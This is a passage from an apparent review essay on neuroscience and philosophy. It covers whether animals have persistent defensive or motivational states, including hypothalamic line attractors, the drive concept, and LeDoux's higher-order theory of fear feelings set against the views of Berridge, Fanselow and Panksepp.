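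Feedback from the body can also keep a state going. Anderson and Adolphs point out that a state changes the heart, the gut and behavior, and that the brain detects these changes, which can then alter the state. In the equation, any path through which activity excites itself adds to w, including one through a racing heart. Whether the animal could feel its heart would then matter a good deal to how long the state lasts, though not necessarily to the first response.

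### A latch

A leaky state fades over time, but an animal in danger may need a state that lasts until it is safe. A latch is a unit that turns on after a brief input and stays on until another input turns it off, so it can maintain such a state.

Let s be 1 when the latch is on and 0 when it is off, and let u be its input. At each step,

s(t) = 1 if 0.6 × s(t−1) + u(t) is more than 0.5, and otherwise s(t) = 0

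The latch multiplies its last value by 0.6, adds the new input, and compares the result with 0.5:

| Step | Event | Input u | 0.6 × last value + u | State s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 (off) |
| 2 | Cat appears | 1 | 1 | 1 (on) |
| 3 | Cat has gone | 0 | 0.6 | 1 (on) |
| 4 | Still no cat | 0 | 0.6 | 1 (on) |
| 5 | Animal reaches its burrow | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 (off) |
| 6 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 (off) |

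The input is 0 at steps 1, 3, 4 and 6, but the latch is off at steps 1 and 6 and on at steps 3 and 4, so its state depends on earlier inputs. It also tolerates some noise, because an input has to exceed 0.5 to turn it on, and once on, it stays on as long as the input is above −0.1. If the input stayed at 0 after step 4, the latch would still be on at step 400.

A latch fits the last of the five marks better than a leaky integrator does, because a safety signal turns it off. The mice and flies in these experiments behaved more like leaky integrators, since their defensive behavior faded while they were still in the same enclosure. But the experimenters gave them no clear safety signal, so the results don't show whether one would have ended the state sooner.

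### One variable, several effects

A variable that persists can influence more than one process at a time. Suppose that s sets both how much weight an animal gives to signs of danger and how much it values food:

weight of danger = 1 + 4s

value of food = 4 − 3s

When s is 0, food outweighs danger 4 to 1 and the animal eats. When s is 1, danger outweighs food 5 to 1, and the animal stops eating and watches for the cat. Neither the food nor the faint smell in the air has to change. If s can take values in between, the two are equal when s is about 0.43. An animal whose s starts at 1 and fades with a time constant of 50 seconds would return to its food after about 42 seconds.

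The *SF1* neurons may work somewhat like this. In *Modulation of SF1 Neuron Activity Coordinately Regulates Both Feeding Behavior*, inhibiting them made mice more interested in food, even in a brightly lit open area, after shocks, or near a frightening smell. Stimulating them slowly, twice a second, kept mice away from food. The researchers think the neurons usually regulate feeding but switch to driving escape and defense when they fire fast.

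The level of activity in this region also seems to matter under more natural conditions. *Hypothalamic representation of the imminence of predator threat* reports that fresh cat saliva activated a group of neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus of mice, and that the mice froze more intensely when this group was more active.

Engelke and colleagues found a pathway through which this activity could affect food seeking in rats. Cat odor activated neurons that run from the ventromedial hypothalamus to the front of the paraventricular thalamus, an area whose response to the food signal had changed. Inhibiting this connection reduced defensive behavior when seeking food conflicted with avoiding danger.

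The equations above are too simple to explain those rats' behavior, though. Longer hunger changed their freezing but not their food seeking, and a lower s should have changed both. Hunger would have to act separately on one of these effects, or the two effects would have to depend on partly separate variables.

### Holding any level

A latch can hold only two levels, but aggression and fear come in degrees. A line attractor is a set of activity levels, each of which a network can hold for a long time without input. In the equation for recurrent excitation, the network has a line attractor when w is exactly 1, and its activity stays where the last input left it. When w is slightly below 1, the activity drifts down slowly, and the network is an approximate line attractor.

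In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) found evidence of a line attractor in the lower, outer part of the ventromedial hypothalamus. Activating neurons there makes a male mouse attack, and silencing them stops natural attacks, yet few of them are active specifically during attacks. The researchers suspected that the information lay in the pattern of activity across many neurons.

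They took recordings from six male mice that had met other males in their home cages, and fitted a model that summarizes the neurons' activity as seven or eight patterns, each with its own time constant. In every mouse, one pattern faded much more slowly than the rest, with a time constant of over 100 seconds on average. The researchers measured how far it stood out with a score,

score = log₂(longest time constant / second-longest)

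If the two longest time constants were 100 and 25 seconds, the score would be 2. If they were equal, it would be 0, and there would be no single slow direction for activity to move along.

The slow pattern rose as encounters became more hostile. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.30 while a mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 while it mounted the intruder to assert dominance, and 0.82 during attacks. Attacks lasted about five seconds each, but the pattern stayed high in the pauses between them. It faded over tens of seconds after the researchers removed the intruder. When they introduced a second male 30 to 60 seconds later, activity jumped briefly and then settled near its previous level.

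Across 14 mice, those with longer time constants spent more of their time attacking, and the time constant accounted for 77 percent of the variation in attack time. It is unclear which causes which. A persistent circuit might make a mouse more aggressive, or a history of fighting might make the circuit more persistent.

Another possible, simpler explanation was that the slow pattern reflected the presence of a male rather than aggression, since most of the neurons in it respond to males and male mice attack only males. Nair and colleagues answer with evidence from nursing mothers, which attack intruders of both sexes. A related group of neurons in females is very active when mothers attack either sex, and much less active in females that are not aggressive.

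In the medial preoptic area, another part of the hypothalamus involved in social behavior, different neurons were active during different acts, and there was no slow pattern during either mating or fighting. Nair and colleagues suggest that this area helps select actions, while the ventromedial hypothalamus may track the intensity of motivation.

### Pushing the network

A pattern of activity can change slowly because the network sustains it, or because the network receives slowly changing input from elsewhere. Recordings alone can't distinguish between these explanations. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested them by adding activity to the network and observing whether the added activity persisted.

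The method requires the researchers to hold a mouse's head still, which prevents it from fighting, so each mouse watched another mouse attack an intruder instead. In separate recordings from freely moving mice, about 70 percent of the neurons that contributed to the slow pattern had been the same whether a mouse was fighting or watching a fight. After removing the fighting mice, the researchers used a laser to activate five chosen neurons for two seconds at a time, with 20 seconds between pulses.

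When the researchers activated neurons from the slow pattern, each pulse raised that pattern's activity. The activity sank between pulses but stayed above its starting level, and it leveled off after the third pulse. When they activated neurons from a faster pattern, the activity jumped and then fell back. In another test, they raised the slow pattern before activating the fast neurons, and the network returned to its new, higher level instead of its original one. Activating randomly chosen neurons changed neither pattern.

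This is good evidence that the network can hold different levels of activity, because the researchers were not supplying a slow input and the mouse was not watching a fight. The neurons also seemed to excite one another. Activating a single slow neuron raised activity in other slow neurons, including ones too far from the laser for stray light to explain it. Among the eight mice tested, activity faded more slowly in those with stronger connections of this kind.

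The mice did not visibly change their behavior during these pulses, so although the experiment shows that the network can sustain activity, it doesn't show that this activity keeps a mouse aggressive. Activating five neurons in a restrained mouse may be too little to produce aggression.

Vinograd and colleagues then simulated networks to see which kinds of connection could sustain activity for the 50 to 200 seconds they had measured. Networks with fast synapses could not do this at the connection density the real neurons seemed to have, but networks that combined fast inhibition with a slow signal lasting about 20 seconds could. With the slow signal, the simulations also worked across a wide range of connection densities, as the simple formula would suggest.

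Related work by Mountoufaris and colleagues (2024) provides more direct evidence for a slow chemical. According to Vinograd and colleagues' summary, both aggression and the line attractor depend on these neurons' receptors for one or both of two neuropeptides, oxytocin and vasopressin. This connects the attractor to behavior better than the laser experiment does, but the receptors might also affect aggression in a way unrelated to persistence.

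Hormones may determine whether such a network can hold activity. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* describes a similar slow pattern in female mice during mating. The pattern appears and disappears over days with the reproductive cycle and is stronger in more receptive females.

### How far this applies to defense

The evidence for defense is less complete. Nair and colleagues note that defensive neurons in the upper part of the ventromedial hypothalamus connect locally to one another, as a loop would require. Vinograd and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had previously perturbed individual neurons of a continuous attractor in a living mammal, but their own test concerned aggression. The defensive neurons might hold activity in another way, for instance as separate latches for different threats.

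The time constants measured so far are also too short for some defensive states. With a time constant of 200 seconds, activity falls to 5 percent after ten minutes and to almost nothing after an hour, but the rats in the burrows cried for one to two hours. Hormones could have kept them sensitive for part of that time, and a latch could have kept them alarmed for all of it. Each rat's cries may also have helped to keep the others crying.

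## Is there one state, or several responses that occur together?

In the equations of section 5, a single variable set both an animal's caution and its interest in food. A real rat might have no such variable. A cat's odor could make the rat freeze, change its heart rate, sharpen its attention and store a memory, all through separate pathways. These responses would usually occur together because the odor causes all of them. "Defensive state" would then be a name for the correlation among them, and saying that the rat froze because it was in a defensive state would not explain why it froze.

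The objection is most serious if each response can change without the others, and some clearly can. In Engelke and colleagues' experiment, longer hunger reduced freezing but did not restore food seeking. Ketamine shortened the long eye closure after a puff of air but did not change the blink.

Explaining behavior by a drive can also be circular, as Schultheiss and Wirth (2018) illustrate with aggression. If a researcher infers an aggressive drive from an animal's attacks and then uses the drive to explain those attacks, the drive adds nothing. Evidence from the brain can avoid this problem because it doesn't come from the behavior being explained.

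### Miller's test

In the 1950s, the American psychologist Neal Miller worked out when a hidden variable such as thirst is worth assuming. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution, and can then measure how much the rat drinks, how fast it presses a bar for water, and how much bitter quinine must be added to the water before the rat refuses it. A theory without thirst needs nine rules, one for the effect of each cause on each measure. A theory with thirst needs only six, three linking the causes to thirst and three linking thirst to the measures.

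Linking m causes to n measures takes m × n rules without the hidden variable and m + n with it. With one cause and one measure, the variable only adds a step. With two of each, there are four rules either way. With ten of each, the variable reduces the number of rules from 100 to 20.

Treating thirst as a single state is justified only if its measures change together. If thirst is a single quantity, two causes that produce the same amount of it should have the same effect on every measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a day without water and a salt injection each make a rat press a lever for water 20 times a minute. The rat should then drink the same amount in both cases. If it drinks 10 milliliters after the day without water and 15 after the injection, either thirst has more than one part or one of the causes has a side effect.

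Different measures of hunger often disagreed on this kind of test. In Miller's experiments, the amount rats ate leveled off after about a day without food, but they continued to press faster and tolerate more quinine the longer they went without it. A single hunger state could still explain this, because stomach capacity limits how much a rat can eat. It is harder to explain the brain-damaged rats in section 2, which ate more but worked less for food. Either hunger has separable parts, or the damage changed eating without changing hunger.

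Learned actions also don't always change at the same time as other responses to a need. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Summary*, an outline of a textbook chapter on motivation, notes that hunger or thirst affects a learned action only if the animal has already learned what the reward is worth in that condition. A rat that has never eaten a food while hungry may therefore eat more of it before working harder to get it.

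Two responses can have a single cause even if they don't rise together. In Kunwar and colleagues' mice, activating the same *SF1* neurons with light caused both freezing and running, but running required more light, so freezing could fall as running rose. A researcher who looked only for positive correlations would wrongly conclude that the two responses had separate causes. Miller's test therefore needs to compare causes that produce the same level of the state.

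### Drives and arousal come apart

Robert Hinde, a British ethologist, made a similar criticism of drives in 1959 and 1960. Related acts, such as those involved in feeding or courtship, did not reliably increase and decrease together, although researchers often assumed that a single drive caused them all. Hinde also rejected the idea that drive is energy that builds up and is used up by action. An animal often stops because of a stimulus rather than because it has used up its drive, as the dogs in section 2 did once they had tasted and swallowed water.

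Kou Murayama and Hayley Jach cite Hinde as a predecessor in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, which concerns human motives such as the need for competence. They deny that these motives cause behavior, and urge psychologists to explain behavior by the mental computations that produce it.

Scarantino's reply, *Motivational constructs* (2025), accepts the call for more detail but not the conclusion about causes. He thinks Murayama and Jach share his view that A causes B if changing A is an effective way to change B. Changing an animal's thirst changes how much it drinks, so thirst is a cause of drinking, even if a finer description of the same process exists. If a finer description always ruled out causes at the coarser level, neurons would rule out mental computations as causes, and subatomic particles would rule out neurons.

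This is a good answer to the claim that states can't be causes because they have parts, but it doesn't show whether a given state is a single thing. An experimenter can change thirst by activating a known group of neurons, but nobody knows of a comparable group that controls everything a rat does when it smells a cat.

The psychologist John Lacey made the best-known case against treating arousal as a single quantity. In 1967 he distinguished arousal of the cortex, arousal of the body and aroused behavior, and argued that each can occur without the others. Atropine, a drug that blocks some effects of acetylcholine, can give an animal the slow brain waves of sleep while it is awake and moving. Bodily measures can also change in opposite directions. When people attend to something outside them, their heart rate often falls while their palms sweat more, although both usually increase during mental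 arithmetic.

Later experiments support Lacey on this point. In *Perceiving blocks of emotional pictures and sounds*, arousing pictures and sounds made people sweat more although their hearts slowed. Over two minutes, the effect on sweating grew while the effects on the heart tended to fade. In *Perceptual Behavior Depends Differently on Pupil-Linked Arousal and Heartbeat Dynamics-Linked Arousal*, rats had to tell touches apart, and their performance was related differently to arousal measured by the pupil than to arousal measured by the heartbeat.

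People also differ in how their hearts respond to a threatening cue. According to *Neuropsychobiology of fear-induced bradycardia in humans*, Hodes, Cook and Lang sorted 148 people by this response. Some people's hearts sped up, which the researchers interpreted as preparation for movement, and others' slowed, which they interpreted as a sign of taking in information.

Some of this disagreement comes from how nerves control the organs. Only sympathetic nerves control the sweat glands, while the heart receives both sympathetic nerves, which speed it up, and parasympathetic nerves, which slow it down. Suppose a picture increases sympathetic activity enough to add 5 beats a minute and parasympathetic activity enough to remove 8. The heart slows by 3 beats a minute while the palms sweat more, even though one event in the brain may have caused both changes.

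Heart rate may also reflect something other than arousal. In *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, people's hearts slowed when they reported more arousal and more unpleasant feelings. When the researchers considered both reports together, only unpleasantness still predicted the slowing. Lacey's evidence is therefore a strong argument against using any one bodily measure to gauge arousal, but a weaker argument against a common cause in the brain.

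LeDoux can accept most of this, because he already separates activity in a survival circuit from general motivation and arousal. Hebb also expected that the arousal system would prove to have several parts. These concessions protect the theory from Lacey, but they also make it harder to refute, because if any response can be missing, an observer needs some other way to tell a partial state from no state.

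### One electrode, several behaviors

Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski (1970) argued in *Reexamination of the role of the hypothalamus in motivation* that the hypothalamus is much less specialized than earlier experiments had seemed to show. In those experiments, electrically stimulating one place in the hypothalamus made a well-fed rat eat, and stimulating another made a rat drink, so each need seemed to have its own center.

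In their experiments, rats could choose among food, water and a block of wood to gnaw. If a rat ate whenever the current was on, the experimenters took away the food and kept stimulating the same place with the same current, on and off for many hours. Many rats began to drink or gnaw instead. When the experimenters returned the food, these rats often divided their time between eating and the new behavior.

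If the current had made the rat hungry, the rat should have searched for food when the food was taken away, not drunk water. Stimulated rats also behaved differently from naturally hungry or thirsty ones. A stimulated rat that drank from a tube often wouldn't drink the same water from a dish, although a thirsty rat would. Valenstein and colleagues concluded that the current made the rat ready to perform some well-established act, rather than hungry or thirsty, and that performing the act was itself rewarding.

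This was evidence against states specific to one need. Defenders answered that electrodes are imprecise, because the current spreads to every neuron nearby, and neurons for eating and drinking may lie side by side. Roy Wise argued in 1968 that the circuits were fixed but an electrode could excite more than one of them. He found that a stronger current could bring out a second behavior at sites that had seemed to produce only one.

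Results from newer methods support this reply, at least for thirst. Activating only thirst neurons (section 4) made sated mice seek water again, and hungry mice sometimes chose water over food. Stimulating a mixture of neurons with an electrode can't show that individual neurons lack a specialty.

But *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* explains that many of Valenstein and colleagues' electrodes did affect motivation, by activating the dopamine system, which makes many kinds of incentives more attractive. Surgeons who stimulated related systems in patients saw similarly varied results. One man suddenly planned a trip to Cologne Cathedral and went the next day, and two neurologists reported that a woman had fallen in love with them. Drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors in people with Parkinson's disease can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or sex, and a patient who develops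 one of these compulsions may also develop another.

In Berridge's account, learning tends to narrow this general motivation to one target as stimulation is repeated. That could explain why a rat kept eating until the experimenters removed its food, and why it kept its new habit when the food returned. So the current may have mainly activated the general part of motivation, while the objects in the cage and the rat's history determined the target.

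Even the specific part may be divisible. Stimulating a group of hunger neurons makes mice eat, and mice may later avoid a flavor that accompanied the stimulation, which suggests that the stimulation was unpleasant. But in other experiments, mice worked to turn on the same kind of neurons. So the urge to eat can occur with or without unpleasantness, which drive theorists considered its essence.

### Desire and fear from the same place

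The nucleus accumbens is a more extreme example of one place with several functions. Berridge describes experiments in which researchers blocked the excitatory transmitter glutamate by injecting tiny amounts of a drug into its outer part, the shell. Injections near the front made rats eat two to four times as much as usual. Injections near the back made tame rats bite the hand of anyone who tried to pick them up, or kick their bedding forward as wild rodents do at a snake.

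Changing the room could reverse the effect. In a bright, noisy room, places toward the front that usually produced eating produced fear instead. Many places toward the back switched from producing fear to producing eating when the room was dark and quiet. Only the places at the far front and far back kept the same effect in every room.

Neuroscientists sometimes call a part of the brain with one fixed function a module. Most of the shell behaves more as if it had modes that change with the circumstances, so activity recorded in the middle of the shell would not indicate whether the rat was attracted or afraid.

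Desire and fear may still be different states. The injections caused eating only if dopamine could act on D1 receptors, and fear only if it could act on both D1 and D2 receptors. Desire and fear therefore depend on partly different circuitry, even when they start from the same place. Blocking all dopamine receptors there eliminated both, which fits LeDoux's view that opposite motivations share some general machinery.

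The injections also give reason to doubt how LeDoux groups needs. Toward the back of the shell, a drug that mimics the inhibitory transmitter GABA produced disgust as well as fear, and rats gaped at sugar as if it were bitter. The glutamate blocker produced only fear. Fear protects an animal from attackers and disgust protects it from poison, mostly through different circuits. LeDoux could call both reactions defensive, but "defense" may then be too broad to count as one need.

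### Are there dedicated circuits at all?

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett took this doubt furthest when she argued in 2006 that categories such as fear and anger are not natural kinds, meaning groups whose members share an underlying property that supports scientific generalizations. Scarantino explains the argument by comparing two everyday words, water and air. Water is always H₂O, so chemists can make general discoveries about it, while air is a mixture and appears in few chemical laws. In Barrett's view, fear is like air because its measures correlate weakly and no circuit is active in all cases of fear and in nothing else.

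This argument is weaker against LeDoux's theory than against theories of basic emotions, because he defines survival circuits by what they do for the animal and leaves the feeling of fear aside. But if freezing, fleeing and hiding depend on different circuits, "defensive state" could be a mixture too. Scarantino defends motivational states in general, but he raises the same objection to the need for competence, which is supposed to explain both a student's choice of a major and a rat's exploration of a maze.

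Pessoa agrees that the brain has no specialized emotion circuits, but for a different reason: he thinks the border between emotion and the rest of the brain is too vague for such circuits to exist. Networks are temporary coalitions of brain regions, and a region can belong to several at once and to different degrees. In an invented example, the amygdala might have a membership of 0.5 in a network that responds to threat, 0.3 in one that assigns value and 0.2 in one that directs attention, and these numbers would shift with the situation.

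Barrett and other "constructionists" argue that emotions are built from a set of basic operations that also serve other purposes. Pessoa rejects the basic operations as well, and he doubts the usual view that the cortex controls lower regions. He thinks the prefrontal cortex, amygdala and hippocampus together determine how an animal responds when it learns that a tone no longer predicts a shock. Many researchers say that the prefrontal cortex suppresses the amygdala during this learning, but the amygdala also sends signals to the prefrontal cortex, and the hippocampus sends signals to both.

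If he is right, the pattern of brain activity for a state should vary greatly with the task. A brain imaging study he discusses gives this some support. The patterns that predicted people's emotional experience covered many brain systems, and no single system was necessary or sufficient. But their ability to predict emotion is also evidence of some regularity. On a smaller scale, most of the neurons in Vinograd and colleagues' slow aggressive pattern were the same whether a mouse was fighting or watching a fight. A state may therefore have a fairly stable core in the hypothalamus and a more variable pattern elsewhere.

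### Common cause, coordination or coincidence

Separating three claims makes the dispute easier to settle. The boldest claim is that all the responses have a common cause, some lasting condition in the brain. A more modest claim is that the responses have many causes that affect one another, so they are coordinated without a single controller. The most skeptical claim is that the responses occur together only because the same stimulus triggers each of them separately.

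Correlations between responses can help distinguish one state from several separate responses only if the stimulus stays the same. Suppose a fixed dose of cat odor slows a rat's heart on 70 percent of trials and leaves the rat with a lasting memory on 70 percent. If the two responses are independent, they should occur together on about 49 percent of trials. If one internal switch controls both, they should occur together on nearly 70 percent.

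The philosopher Elliott Sober proposed a general procedure of this kind in *Black box inference* (1998), for deciding between models with and without a hidden variable. *Snipping or Editing?* describes how he would use it to test whether chimpanzees understand other minds, by giving them two different tasks. If both tasks depend on one ability, success on one should correlate with success on the other.

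For a frightened rat, the two responses must not interfere with each other physically. Freezing and eating would be a poor choice, since a frozen rat can't eat. A positive result also wouldn't distinguish a common cause from coordination, because responses that affect one another would be correlated too. To separate those, experimenters have to change one thing at a time:

| | Responses vary together under a fixed stimulus | Activating one candidate cause | Blocking one response |
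|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Yes | Produces all of them | Leaves the others unchanged |
| Coordination | Yes | Produces many, depending on the situation | Changes some of the others |
| Mere co-occurrence | No | Produces only one | Leaves the others unchanged |

The evidence least supports the view that these responses merely occur together. When Kunwar and colleagues activated one group of neurons in mice with no predator present, the animals' movements, appetites and stress hormones changed together. This should not have happened if a predator triggered each response separately.

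A single common cause explains thirst well, because one small group of neurons can restore both the behavior and most of the activity across the brain, though parts of the cortex kept their sated pattern. It explains responses to danger less well, because hunger and ketamine can each change one response without changing another, and damage to different parts of the amygdala disrupts different effects of a cue.

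Coordination explains both the shared changes and the exceptions. It also fits the feedback that LeDoux describes, in which arousal and signals from the body alter the circuit that triggered them. Pessoa cites a study of macaques in which switching off the amygdala weakened the correlations in activity among several cortical regions. One part of the brain can therefore affect how other parts work together, although the study did not involve a threat.

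The present evidence favors coordination, with a few groups of neurons that can start most of the process. The prediction in the last column has been tested least. Researchers could test it by presenting the same cat odor to a rat many times while recording across its brain, and on some trials blocking only the change in heart rate, the stress hormones or the release of noradrenaline. If the rat's attention, memory and food seeking then stayed the same, a common cause would become more plausible. If they changed too, the responses would be helping to sustain one another.

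## Is a global organismic state itself an emotion or a feeling?

A rat in a defensive state may or may not feel afraid. We can't tell from the five marks, because they all concern what a state does, as do the four properties Anderson and Adolphs look for. LeDoux thinks the state and the feeling are different. In his account, the state is part of the "raw material" from which the brain makes some feelings, and a person feels afraid only when the brain also represents, interprets and labels the state.

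### How LeDoux's account developed

In 2012 LeDoux proposed that feelings form in a cognitive workspace, a network of areas mainly in the frontal and parietal cortex that combines information for use in thinking. If a person meets a bear, the workspace receives information about the bear and its surroundings, the active survival circuit, the brain's arousal and the body's responses, along with relevant memories. The brain compares this combination with memories of earlier states, and a feeling begins. The feeling may be only a vague, unpleasant agitation, or it may resemble how the person felt when last in danger. Words make it more specific, and English has more than 30 words for varieties of fear, such as panic, worry and trepidation.

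LeDoux is therefore cautious about attributing feelings to animals. Most other mammals lack the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area of the frontal lobe important to the human workspace, and none has human language. He accepts that they may have simpler feelings, but doubts that anyone can find out for certain.

Two years later, LeDoux compared a feeling to a soup. Onions, garlic and chicken exist whether or not anyone makes soup, and adding curry paste makes it a different soup. Similarly, arousal, memories and activity in a survival circuit are not feelings, but they can combine to make one. No single ingredient is essential to fear. As Scarantino explains LeDoux's view, a person can fear freezing to death while the circuit for body temperature is active, or fear an election result with no survival circuit active.

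In *Feelings*, LeDoux (2015) placed this process in working memory, which holds information briefly for use. He did not know whether the motive state enters working memory as a whole or only as components. He traced his interest in unconscious processes to his work in the 1970s with Michael Gazzaniga on patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. LeDoux and Gazzaniga showed one patient's left hemisphere a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snow scene. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, chose a picture of a shovel. Asked why, he answered with his left hemisphere that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He had made up a plausible reason for an action whose real cause he could not report. Gazzaniga concluded that consciousness interprets behavior that often has unconscious causes, and LeDoux's account of fear builds on this idea.

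### The higher-order theory

In 2014, LeDoux suggested that feeling afraid may require knowing that the danger concerns oneself. LeDoux and Brown (2017), in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, made this a requirement, which they summarized as "no you, no emotion". Their theory adapts an older philosophical idea that a mental state becomes conscious only when the mind also represents that state. First-order theorists such as Ned Block reject this idea and hold that activity in the visual cortex can be enough for a visual experience, even one that the person cannot report.

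On LeDoux and Brown's account, when you see a snake at your feet, your visual cortex represents the snake, and your brain combines that representation in working memory with what you know about snakes. You are not yet aware of anything. When your brain represents that combination again, you become aware that a dangerous snake is present. If the combination includes memories about yourself, you become aware that the snake could harm you.

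Being aware that you are looking at a snake isn't enough for fear, since you can be just as aware that you are looking at a pencil. The snake also activates your defensive survival circuit, whose effects on the brain and body reach the same cortical network that supports this awareness.

LeDoux and Brown added the second layer of representation partly because of Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people who have lost their sight have vivid visual hallucinations. In rare cases, their visual cortex is so badly damaged that it probably represents very little. Their experience therefore seems to depend on something beyond sensory activity.

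A review of LeDoux's later book *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human* objects that if consciousness only represents mental contents again, it might be just another part of cognition. This is a serious problem for the theory, which must explain why one layer of representation produces awareness while the layer below it does not. LeDoux suggests that loops between brain areas may have to sustain the activity, but unconscious states can also depend on such loops.

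According to *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation to Improve Emotional State*, LeDoux still held in 2021 that every emotion involves awareness of oneself. But he told Horgan in 2026 that while writing his 2023 book he had begun to see the self as "an unnecessary construct". He still thinks people use memories and stories to make sense of their lives, so he may have changed his terminology more than his view of what an emotion requires.

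### Defensive responses without reported fear

LeDoux relies on human evidence because people can say what they feel. When experimenters show people a threatening picture too briefly for them to notice it, the amygdala and the body can still respond. The people report no particular feeling, even when asked to look for one. Some people with damage to the visual cortex respond similarly to threats in the part of their visual field where they say they see nothing.

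Memory of a threat can also be separate from the bodily response to it. People with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for remembering events, can learn to respond to a signal that something unpleasant is coming without remembering the training. People with amygdala damage remember the training but don't develop the bodily response.

These results support LeDoux's claim that a survival circuit can work without a reported feeling, but they don't show that a global organismic state can. A picture seen for a fraction of a second may cause only the circuit's rapid activity, not the slower global state. The evidence would be much stronger if a person stayed in a defensive state for an hour, with changes in attention, appetite and hormones, and sincerely reported feeling nothing.

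Block could also reply that a person may have an experience without being able to report it. LeDoux and Brown find such experiences hard to imagine and harder to test. The difficulty of testing them is a good reason for scientists to rely on reports, but it doesn't show that unreported experiences never occur.

### Fear without an amygdala

A woman known as SM has a disease that damaged her amygdala. According to Science News' *Nothing to fear but suffocation*, she laughs at horror films, grabs dangerous snakes and stays calm around men with knives.

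Feinstein and colleagues (2013), in *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, asked SM and two other patients with damage to both amygdalae to inhale 35 percent carbon dioxide. All three had panic attacks. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013) reports that the patients gasped and tried to tear off their masks after one deep breath. They later described the experience as panic and said it was completely new to them. This surprised the researchers because earlier work had found that the mouse amygdala detects carbon dioxide directly and produces fear.

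LeDoux thought the result should surprise only people who believed the amygdala creates feelings of fear. The British Psychological Society asked whether the patients felt fear as other people do, but noted that SM talks about fear appropriately. The patients also behaved as if they were terrified, which makes their reports more believable.

The experiment shows that people can report intense fear without a working amygdala, but not that the feeling came from the cortex. Feinstein suspects that the need for air activates a more basic brain system. If so, another survival circuit was active in these patients. That circuit could have supplied the raw material for a feeling, as LeDoux would expect, or produced the feeling itself.

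LeDoux and Brown predict that damage to a survival circuit should weaken feelings of fear without eliminating them. If they are right, damage to the cortical network should remove the feeling while leaving the defensive state largely intact, and testing this would be just as useful. They cite evidence that disrupting the prefrontal or parietal cortex impairs awareness of visual stimuli, but this doesn't show that it would also remove feelings of fear.

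### An emotion that nobody feels

Scarantino agrees with LeDoux that defensive behavior and feelings come from different circuits, and he is sympathetic to higher-order theories. But he uses "basic fear" for the motive state itself, whether or not anyone feels it, and "feeling of fear" for the experience. An animal or an infant could then have basic fear even if it felt nothing.

LeDoux reserves "fear" for the feeling because people kept misreading his work on the amygdala as an explanation of how fear feels. Scarantino replies that the everyday meaning of "fear" is less clear than LeDoux assumes. When people say that Tom shot the bear because he was afraid, they are using fear to explain what he did. Scarantino also thinks scientists should choose definitions for scientific reasons, as astronomers did when they stopped calling Pluto a planet.

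In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge also argues that emotions are objective processes that people may or may not feel. In one experiment he describes, researchers showed thirsty people happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. People shown happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and offered to pay more for it, than people shown neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect. Neither happy nor angry faces changed how people rated their mood.

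These opposite effects suggest that the faces did more than raise arousal. LeDoux could accept this and still say that the faces changed people's motivation without causing an emotion. Berridge would call the same change an unconscious emotional reaction, so the experiment can't show which of them is right about the word "emotion".

Berridge's objection to LeDoux's treatment of animals is stronger. LeDoux accepts other people's reports of their feelings even though he can't be certain they are accurate, but he treats the same lack of certainty about animals as a reason to assume that their defensive states are nonconscious "until proven otherwise". Berridge calls this a double standard. LeDoux answers that people have similar brains and can compare their experiences. That is a good reason to be more confident about another person's feelings than about a rat's, but not to start by assuming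 that the rat feels nothing.

Berridge also doubts that verbal reports are as reliable as LeDoux suggests. People often invent explanations for their own reactions, as the patient with the shovel did, and a computer program can talk about enjoying a sunset without enjoying it. This is relevant to how we interpret what language models say about themselves.

### Fear as a whole system of defense

Michael Fanselow, a neuroscientist who studies defensive behavior, uses "fear" more broadly than either LeDoux or Scarantino. In *Emotion, motivation and function* (2018), he defines it as the whole system that evolved to protect animals from predators, including its brain circuits, bodily changes, behavior and conscious experience. To identify an emotion, researchers must specify its evolutionary function, what activates it, the responses it produces, and the circuit that connects them. A person's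 report of feeling afraid is one of those responses, like freezing or a rise in blood pressure. The emotion can still exist when one response is missing.

But Fanselow also suggests that the feeling of strong fear could, by filling consciousness, stop an animal from doing anything except defending itself. As evidence that fear makes behavior less flexible, he notes that rats often fail to learn to press a lever to avoid a shock, although they easily learn to press it for food. This failure shows that danger limits what the rats can do, but their defense circuits could impose that limit without any conscious feeling.

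This disagreement matters for treating anxiety. Fanselow and Zachary Pennington warned that giving subjective experience the central role would return psychiatry to the "dark ages", according to LeDoux's interview with Horgan. LeDoux said that drugs that change defensive responses in animals may ease a patient's bodily symptoms but will never effectively relieve the feelings. He was more optimistic in 2015, when he wrote that reducing the arousal of a defensive state would change how fear or anxiety feels. Researchers could compare how much a treatment changes patients' defensive responses with how much it changes the fear they report.

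### Panksepp's raw feelings

Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in animals, held that the subcortical circuits that organize defensive behavior also produce the feeling of fear. On his view, the cortex lets a person think and talk about the feeling but does not create it. A rat could therefore feel afraid without being able to reflect on its fear. All mammals share much of this circuitry, and Panksepp took this and similarities in their behavior as evidence that they also share basic feelings.

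Panksepp also relied on electrical stimulation of deep brain sites, which animals will work to turn on or off, as we would expect if the stimulation felt good or bad. But working for something doesn't prove feeling it. Berridge describes people addicted to cocaine who, under some conditions, worked for doses so low that they reported no effect.

LeDoux and Brown object that Panksepp called these states felt while also describing them as "perhaps truly unconscious". They think he showed only that subcortical circuits provide unconscious information that the cortex can use. Human reports can't easily settle whether these states are felt, because people need their cortex to report a feeling. If someone with cortical damage reports no fear, the person may have lost the feeling or only the ability to notice and describe it.

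### What remains after agreeing on the words

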